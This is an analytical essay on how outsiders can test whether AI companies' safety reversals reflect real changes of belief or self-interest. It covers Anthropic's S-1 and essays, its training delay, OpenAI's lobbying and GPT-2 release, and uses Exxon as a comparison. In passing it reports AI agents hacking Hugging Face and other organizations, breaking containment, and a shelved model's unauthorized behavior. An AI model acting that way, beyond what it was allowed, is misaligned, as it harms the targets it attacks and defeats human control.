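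Evidence and incentive can also arrive together. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, and Altman said within weeks that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source. That August OpenAI released two open-weight models. DeepSeek's release was evidence that keeping weights secret no longer prevented other people from getting strong models. It also threatened to take developers away from OpenAI. Since the evidence and the incentive came from the same release, we can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI was responding to one or both.

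Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also tested advisers who saw the clue and the commission on the same screen. These advisers behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. If company leaders react the same way, the stakes will bias how they interpret a rival's release, even though they learn the facts and the stakes at the same moment.

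## Whether investors, lawmakers and the public hear the same thing

A company usually has to explain a reversal both to investors, who like to hear that the change will make money, and to lawmakers and the public, who want to know that it is safe. If the invented company tells the public that it dropped its safety test because the test was unreliable, but tells investors that the test worked but cost too much, it has told at least one of them something it doesn't believe.

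Some audiences can also punish a falsehood more easily than others. Before first selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in that document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A chief executive's blog post rarely carries that risk. When the two conflict, the filing is usually better evidence of what the company believes, at least about facts that would deter investors. The law does much less to stop a company from exaggerating a danger.

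Inconsistent messages are mainly evidence of pretext, meaning that the company gives reasons it doesn't believe. Leaders who have sincerely talked themselves into a convenient conclusion will tell everybody the same thing, so consistent messages don't rule out rationalization. Messages can also differ without any deception if the company's lawyers and policy staff never compared drafts.

### What counts as a contradiction

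An outsider should first choose one claim specific enough to be true or false, such as "the safety test often misses dangerous models", and then collect what the company told each audience about it within the same few months. If the statements are years apart, the company may have changed its mind in between.

Next she asks whether the statements could all be true. The company could tell the public that the test is unreliable and tell investors that dropping it will bring the next release forward by six months. An honest company might well say both, since they differ only in emphasis. But true statements can still mislead if, for example, only the investors learn that the earlier release is worth $2 billion. Lawmakers may then trust the company's account of the research more than they should. It helps to ask whether either audience would have decided differently after hearing what the other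 heard.

### ExxonMobil on climate change

The best-known study of this kind is about the oil company Exxon. In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming decades earlier. The company accused the journalists of quoting selectively and invited the public to read all the documents. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) coded 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications*: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 New York Times "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion articles.

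One proposition they tracked was that climate change is real and human-caused. After allowing for doubts reasonable at the time, they found that 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the peer-reviewed ones acknowledged it. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. A gap of about 70 points on a single proposition is hard to explain as a difference of emphasis.

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for and written it. It later objected that Supran and Oreskes had compared research that was mostly Exxon's with advertisements that were mostly Mobil's, although the two were separate companies until 1999. This was a fair point about method, since two companies can disagree without either being inconsistent. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes answered with more documents, reporting that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research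 while its advertisements challenged the science, that Exxon had spread doubt too, and that the merged company continued to do so.

ExxonMobil might still have defended the advertisements by calling its scientists' early projections too uncertain to rely on. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared company scientists' projections from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. By its measure, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. Their average "skill score" was 72%, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are "wrong in their conclusions".

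Outsiders have far fewer internal papers from AI companies, so they mostly have to compare statements that the companies chose to make.

### Anthropic's essay and its stock market filing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing AI development had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that he had recently become convinced it was necessary. He gave two reasons: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Anthropic was then preparing for what would be the largest stock market listing in history. It published its S-1 on October 26, six weeks after the essay, so outsiders can compare what it told investors with what Amodei had told the public.

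The two messages are close on existential risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company said exists even "within our organization". The warning was already in a draft that investors saw in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. But the messages may differ on how likely the worst outcome is. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026). The warning that AI "could" pose such a risk would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

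Anthropic's messages are also consistent on whether it will slow down alone. Amodei called for a slower pace, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking by itself was giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside the company. Limiting the pace of development would require other companies to join and governments to help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, reviewed the filing and found the same position. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described a growing consensus among AI's leaders that development might have to slow but that no company could afford to slow down alone. Investors had reason to care about the pace, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

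The widest difference concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wrote in the essay that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic did warn investors that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

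A company could honestly hold both views, believing that everyone should go slowly but expecting to lose if it did so alone. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that Amodei was asking for a "speed limit" on self-improvement that would apply to Anthropic's rivals too. But "if at all" leaves open the possibility that nobody should pursue self-improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a business plan that depends on it. Investors would also want to know that the chief executive was asking governments to restrict the plan they were funding. They could find that out from his essay, so Anthropic can hardly have hoped to hide it from them.

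### How much the filing proves

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission in the filing while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

There is evidence against this reading. Anthropic spent more than 90 pages on risks, nearly a third of the filing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and described its approach as "different" from "that of a typical company". The page count is the weakest evidence, since most of those pages could be about ordinary business risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told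 CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

The warning about humanity is also weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Before the filing came out, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk until it had to describe the risk in a document that its officers and directors sign. But a company can be held liable for leaving a danger out, and including one can protect it. John Coffee, a securities-law expert, said in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosure would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. Good lawyers would have recommended the warning whether or not the leaders believed it, so it was about equally likely to appear either way.

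Legal caution could also explain why Anthropic sounded less willing to make sacrifices in its filing than Amodei does in public. Investors might have sued if it had promised them it would give up revenue for safety and then failed to. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it concluded it couldn't do so safely. Anthropic also delayed training that month, so the filing may have understated what it was prepared to do. Even if the caution was innocent, an outsider should give less weight to a promise the company makes only where nobody can enforce it.

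Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compared the filing with the essay in a letter to Amodei on October 27. She quoted the warning of existential risk and Amodei's remark that commercial incentives could make AI's dangers worse, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant*. She argued that the listing would speed up the development he wanted to slow, and asked ten questions, with answers due by November 3. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a journalist's query about the letter, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* quotes Warren as saying, the day before the shares began trading, that the company "fails to answer for" the threats to Americans' retirements and the financial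 system. She could have meant that Anthropic hadn't replied or that its reply didn't satisfy her.

Her complaint is about Anthropic's conduct more than its honesty, since investors and the public had both heard about the danger. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether different audiences heard the same thing. It compares Amodei's call for a slowdown with Anthropic's boast to investors of a $30 trillion potential market. But a company can expect to reach a large market slowly, so the two claims don't contradict each other unless Anthropic also told investors it would get there soon.

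Two explanations for OpenAI's delayed listing could both be true and still leave the cause in doubt. Sam Altman said in September that the safety situation made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". According to the article that quoted Coffee, OpenAI had previously indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year. Altman's worry may have been sincere, but if OpenAI couldn't have listed in 2026 anyway, the worry didn't cause the delay.

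### What lawmakers hear in private

Lobbying is harder to check than a public filing because outsiders usually learn only what a company says in public. An early exception came in June 2023, when *Time* magazine published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included a paper on the draft of the EU's AI Act that OpenAI had sent officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not by itself a high-risk system, and opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for regulation.

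The two statements conflict less than they seem to. They were made eight months apart, and in that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Someone can also think GPT-3 fairly safe and still want licenses for much more powerful models. OpenAI said that it had written the paper at the request of policymakers and that the Act had changed substantially since. Altman's remarks in Europe later in May 2023 are a better comparison. He warned that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, and then said that it had no plans to leave. He supported regulation in general but objected to the law actually under consideration. It is reasonable to object to a particular law, but a company that does so every time one is proposed doesn't want regulation.

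In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin similarly accuses Anthropic's representatives of talking about alignment in public but telling officials little more about existential risk than OpenAI's lobbyists do. He offers no record of those conversations, so outsiders can't compare them with Anthropic's public statements.

In October 2026, someone gave the press a version of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a small number of congressional offices. The leak let readers compare Anthropic's public position with the text the offices had received, though not with what its staff had told them in person. In public, Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only if it passed a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz thought the draft overrode state laws without providing one. He also objected that the Commerce Department would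 have to persuade a court before it could block a dangerous model. He thought the government should be able to block the model first and argue the case afterwards. He also criticized the draft's threshold for catastrophe, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which the Hugging Face attack would not have reached.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a public reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that it put the company's public policy framework into legislative language, didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and took its threshold from existing California law. He also said that some of the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. He pointed to provisions that Anthropic had added after the summer's incidents. One would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally,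 and another would require companies to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems. By his description, the reporting rule would seem to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, whatever the damage.

But Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws to "better match the intentions" of its framework, conceding that lawmakers had received something different from what the public had. The difference could have come from careless drafting, or from Anthropic asking in private for more than it would defend in public. Anthropic announced the correction only after the leak.

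Bills are often compromises, and Mowshowitz accepts that a draft shows what a company is asking for and may leave out things it would like even more. He objects that Anthropic started with the compromise, which could then become the starting point for negotiation. Cimino answered that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't constrain regulation. The draft's language on state laws would be weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted if one of their offices asked for it, and much stronger evidence if Anthropic put it in before anyone asked. Earlier drafts and emails with the offices could show which happened.

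Cimino's explanation for leaving out limits on the pace of development later gained some support. Part 2 of Amodei's essay outlined legislation that included such limits, along with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Congressional offices can now compare that outline with any bill text Anthropic sends them next.

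## Whether the company has ever updated against its own interest

Whether a safety test works doesn't depend on whether a company would profit from dropping it. A company that follows the evidence should therefore sometimes reach conclusions that cost it money. Suppose the invented company learned one year that an expensive test was useless, and the next year that a cheap test missed dangerous models that a much slower test would catch. If it dropped the expensive test at once but never adopted the slower test, it acted only on the evidence that saved it money.

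When a company changes its mind against its own interest, that interest can't have caused the change. Such a change is weaker evidence about the company's profitable changes of mind. Its leaders can evidently accept unwelcome conclusions, but they may still have rationalized the reversal in question.

### What courts do with statements against interest

American courts usually won't accept what someone said outside court as proof that it was true. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The statement might have cost the speaker money or property, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs supporting evidence that it can be trusted.

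Judges consider the speaker's interest at the time of the statement, and an outsider can do the same with a company. A company that gave up a contract and expected to lose by the decision made a sacrifice, even if the publicity later won it customers.

The hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks that damage the speaker. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted carrying it but said it belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that his admission didn't make the accusation admissible too, since mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie. Similarly, if a company announces an expensive delay and in the same essay asks for laws that would bind its rivals, only the delay is clearly against its interest.

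The rule tests whether people believed what they said, but people also make sacrifices for beliefs they have held all their lives. When a company acts against its interest because of a belief it already held, that is evidence that the belief is sincere. The company has updated against its interest only if it changed a belief and the change went against that interest.

### Counting changes of mind

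An outsider can also count a company's changes of view and ask how many favored the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten did. If each change has the same probability p of favoring the company, and the changes are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability that exactly k of n do:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

If honest learning is as likely to hurt a company as to help it, the chance that exactly nine of ten changes favor the company is about 1%. If interest produces a favorable change 90% of the time, the chance is about 39%. That result is therefore about 40 times as likely under interest as under honest learning.

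An honest company's changes of mind might not go against its interest half the time, because companies' early safety rules may have been too strict. If so, a record of changes that mostly favor the company is much weaker evidence of rationalization.

| Share of honest changes that favor the company | Chance of nine in ten under updating | Chance of nine in ten under interest | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
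| 50% | 1.0% | 38.7% | 40 |
| 70% | 12.1% | 38.7% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 26.8% | 38.7% | 1.4 |

The outsider could estimate the honest rate from the views of people with nothing to gain. If independent researchers who read the same evidence wanted to loosen seven of the ten rules, 70% would be a reasonable guess. At that rate, each change in the company's favor multiplies the odds that it is following its interest by 1.29, and each change against its interest divides them by 3, so one change against its interest outweighs four in its favor.

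Ten edits that the same people made in one rewrite are not independent and may amount to little more than one change of mind. The choice of examples also matters. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of holding contradictory positions that "consistently shift in OpenAI's direction". The post documents some examples, but "consistently" is a claim about the whole record, and a critic has little reason to collect shifts the other way.

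### Calvin and Amodei compare lists

In October 2026, after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, asked what sort of company Anthropic really was. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered him on X on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. Calvin had listed nine items of his own, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out with a summary of Amodei's answers. The last column of this table distinguishes acting on a belief from changing one.

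| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer | Change of view? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4. A team designing its own chips, $500 billion of computing deals, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace | No |
| 5. Version 3 of the RSP, which dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility | Yes, in Anthropic's favor |
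| 6. A separate, weaker compliance framework that doesn't bind internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility | Not clearly |
| 7. A letter to Congress blaming Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration | Could have been handled better | Yes, against its interest, when Anthropic walked the letter back |
| 8. The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | No |
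| 9. The draft bill overriding some state laws | Could have been handled better | Perhaps |

Amodei's own list included Anthropic's support for California's SB-53, its delay of the Mythos models, its clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also cited strict biological safeguards, support for export controls, detailed safety reports, an essay on AI policy and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He said rivals sometimes use the biological safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic.

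Each man chose the items that made his case, so the exchange shouldn't be scored as nine against nine. Most of the items aren't changes of mind either. Amodei said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from Anthropic's long-held strategy of raising the whole industry's standards by building AI responsibly at the frontier. Most of Amodei's own examples seem to follow from old beliefs too. The biological safeguards are a possible exception, since he said Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials and had blocked possible attempts to build weapons. But Anthropic had feared biological weapons for years, so the results may only have confirmed what it already thought.

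The table contains two clear changes of view, the new RSP and the retreat from the letter to Congress. If the honest rate is 70%, one change in each direction gives a likelihood ratio of 0.43, which favors updating. But Anthropic was under pressure over the hacking incidents. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances while it withheld the logs. If the outsider decides that pressure forced the retreat and excludes that change, the ratio is 1.29, which slightly favors interest.

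Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Amodei's list. He accepts that the decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. A forced decision can cost as much as a free one, but it isn't evidence of what the company was willing to give up. In June 2026, for example, US export controls made Anthropic cut off access to two of its models, which may have been expensive. It restored access on July 1, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

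Amodei said a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. He is right that this would make the charge impossible to answer, so anyone who alleges a hidden benefit should say what it was and roughly how much it was worth. He deserves some credit for taking responsibility for mistakes a month before Anthropic's stock market debut. But critics had already exposed those mistakes, so he risked little by admitting them, and the admissions don't make his defense of the new RSP any more reliable.

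The draft bill shows how hard it can be to tell which decisions serve a company's interest. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's policy team had protected the business at the expense of safety. But he quotes Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, who said that someone serious about safety might also want to limit the government's power to shut models down, because a president who disliked an AI company could abuse it.

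### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened far more business than its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million.

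Anthropic could have accepted, since OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. Refusing had benefits, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's US App Store within days and many of Anthropic's staff care about such limits. But the Pentagon had made its threats before Anthropic refused, and it is hard to believe the company expected the publicity to be worth more than the government's goodwill.

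Amodei later apologized for a leaked memo about the dispute, saying it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". Semafor described the apology as an attempt to placate the White House. Taking back his words required little sacrifice, and he did not accept the Pentagon's terms. Because Anthropic already had both restrictions when the dispute began, its refusal is good evidence that it believed in them, but it doesn't show that the company changes its mind when the evidence changes.

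### The delayed release of Mythos

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Such leads don't last, and Constantin noted that by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

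The hidden benefits are harder to rule out here. If criminals had used Mythos, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits or a government ban, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. An outsider would also want to know whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve Mythos widely in February. If it didn't, the safeguards cost it less than four months of sales. In any case, Anthropic already believed that dangerous models needed safeguards before release, so tests of Mythos could have changed its view of that model without changing its view of how to handle dangerous ones.

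### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI lost the revenue from the new model but kept selling its earlier ones.

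It is unclear what OpenAI could have done other than shelve the model. Two months earlier, it had announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face. KTVU also lists attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab, said the agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently blame the company. Another attack by an OpenAI model would have badly damaged the company's reputation, so a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have shelved the model too.

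OpenAI does seem to have changed a plan because of evidence, so this counts as a modest update. But the evidence that the model misbehaved was also evidence that releasing it would be bad for business. Suppose a company that followed the evidence would have shelved the model 90% of the time, and one that followed its interest 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.83, and someone who started out 50% confident that OpenAI was following its interest would drop only to 45%.

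### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training a model. The company wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Scripps News reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

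Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic lost about as much progress on those tasks in a six-week delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before.

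The delay is hard to check because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint, but also says that Anthropic's S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The writer concedes that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in the S-1 would carry legal risk. If the filing did disclose the delay, Anthropic had made the decision before it sold any shares, although the publicity came after the debut.

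Part of the work also protects Anthropic's own property. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up restricted computing clusters that make its weights and technology harder to steal, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that cared only about its shareholders might do much of this before training a more valuable model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. A company concerned only with shareholders would have less reason to move staff to alignment, though customers want well-behaved models too.

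Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes, so we can't infer from the rise what investors thought of the delay. The delay was a sacrifice if Amodei had expected investors to hate it, even if they ended up loving it.

### Capture, publicity and reputation

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), meaning a bid for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time, and a rule that slows everyone equally may help the leader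 stay ahead.

Anthropic answered the charge in a post on X, which The Code archived, by saying that it tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favor smaller competitors. SB-53, for example, exempts companies below a certain size, which helps start-ups but not a large rival that is a few months behind. The November delay is a better answer, because a company that slows down alone gives up the lead that a general slowdown would protect. Anthropic had at least begun to do what Sacks asked.

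Some readers thought the September essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Alberto mentions this among several interpretations in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but takes Amodei at his word. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by November 30, so the delay came too late to help sell those shares. But it could still improve the company's reputation, which had suffered in July when Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations. Berkowitz also suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and a six-week delay would be a small sacrifice to avoid that.

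In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He wants rivals to see the advantage and copy Anthropic. An outsider therefore can't dismiss the delay just because it helped with recruitment, but she should subtract the expected benefit before calling it a sacrifice.

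Of the four acts, the delay is the best candidate for a change of belief against the company's interest. Amodei said in September that he had changed his mind about slowing down, and two months later Anthropic acted on this by delaying. He insists that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same" and that everything is just happening faster. This is compatible with updating, since new facts can change what a company should do without changing its strategy.

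Concluding that it can't build AI safely at all would hurt Anthropic far more. Amodei says the company would then stop, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find this out and act on it. A smaller test comes in January, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. An extension would reduce Anthropic's lead further and probably bring it less publicity than the first six weeks did, especially if a rival had released a stronger model in the meantime.

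## Whether the stated reasons made predictions that held up

Outsiders can check Amodei's promise to extend the delay because it comes with a date. A company's reason for a reversal usually implies something about the future too. If the invented company was right that its safety test measures danger poorly, other researchers who try the test should find the same. An outsider can write down what the reason implies and later compare it with what happened.

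### From a reason to a prediction

1. Write the reason as a causal claim. "The test is outdated" is too vague to check. "We dropped the test because it misses dangerous models that other tests catch" names a fault and ties it to the decision.
2. Work out what people should observe if the claim is true, and by when. A prediction without a deadline can never fail.
3. Decide what will count as a success before looking at the results. For example, the test might have to miss at least a quarter of the models that other tests flag.
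4. Keep only the predictions on which updating and interest disagree. The company will probably release its next model sooner under either explanation, so an early release doesn't help.

The last step rules out many predictions that look useful, because a company driven by interest can still be right about the test. Predictions about the company's own conduct are often better at distinguishing the explanations. A company that dropped a bad test because it worries about dangerous models should look for a better test, while a company that wanted to be rid of testing has much less reason to.

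### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts was. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of predictions, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Someone who believes a prediction has a 70% chance of coming true should expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she says 90%.

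Suppose the outsider makes three predictions about the invented company for the next year. She gives each one two probabilities, one assuming the company changed its mind and one assuming it followed its interest.

| Prediction (invented numbers) | Probability under updating | Probability under interest | Came true? | Squared error, updating | Squared error, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers confirm that the test misses dangerous models | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
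| The company adopts a replacement test before its next major release | 70% | 20% | No | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| The company still advertises that an older model passed the test | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The interest explanation did slightly better. If the three outcomes are independent, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 in its favor, so the outsider should hardly change her mind. With so few predictions, a single outcome can decide the result. If the company had adopted a replacement test, the scores would have been 0.05 for updating and 0.35 for interest, and the likelihood ratio would have been more than 8 to 1 in favor of updating.

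AI companies rarely attach probabilities to their reasons, so someone else usually has to. The score then depends partly on how that person interprets the company. A hostile critic could claim that an honest company would have been 95% likely to adopt a replacement test. The score for updating would then worsen from 0.18 to 0.32, even though the company had done nothing different.

It helps if people with different sympathies write down their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. If the result depends on whose probabilities the outsider uses, the predictions haven't settled the question. This can't be done for old cases, because anyone who assigns probabilities now already knows what happened. For those cases, comparing what the company predicted with what happened is more honest than calculating a score.

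### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was holding back the full version of GPT-2 because people could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It listed misleading news, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam as possible misuses. It also expected the delay to limit who could copy the model at first, giving researchers time to discuss what to do. Its reasons therefore implied that people would misuse such a model and that withholding it would give researchers that time.

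The delay did gain some time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with a version that MIT Technology Review said was 8% of the full size. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full version. Such delays don't always work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

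The prediction about misuse is harder to judge. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But until then most people had only the smaller versions, so withholding the full model may have prevented the misuse.

OpenAI's research partners had at least shown that misuse was possible. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although some of the GPT-2 samples were hand-picked. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

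Misuse did come with later models. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be common. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Spam was on the 2019 list, so a generous scorer would count the prediction as a success, but not one who was looking for political disinformation. In *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations and networks that year as of October. It had set no deadline in 2019, so nobody can say whether the prediction failed or came true five years late. These counts also come from OpenAI, which benefits from seeming vigilant.

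Some critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt. OpenAI could have stopped after the publicity in February, but it went on to work with four research institutions. This is weak evidence against the critics, because the research kept GPT-2 in the news. The release of the full model is much stronger evidence against another suspicion, that OpenAI wanted to keep GPT-2 as a trade secret.

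### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI justified its for-profit company by predicting how much money it would need. In March 2019, it wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff in the coming years, and that no existing legal structure let it raise enough while serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). That October, Altman said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019).

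OpenAI certainly needed billions, but whether Altman's own version of the prediction came true depends on the period we count, because he hadn't said whether he meant one year or the total. Vanian compared OpenAI with the charity United Way, which said it raised $4.6 billion every year. OpenAI beat that figure with a single $6.6 billion funding round in 2024, but United Way would raise $46 billion in a decade at that rate.

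The claim that a nonprofit couldn't have raised the money is also plausible. OpenAI's nonprofit raised $137 million in cash donations and more than $100 million in cloud credits and discounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024). The cash was less than a seventh of the $1 billion that Musk had urged the founders to announce. Even Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI, says that in 2019 OpenAI "believed it needed more capital than it could raise in donations". But once investors could put money into the for-profit company, nobody could find out how much donors would have given.

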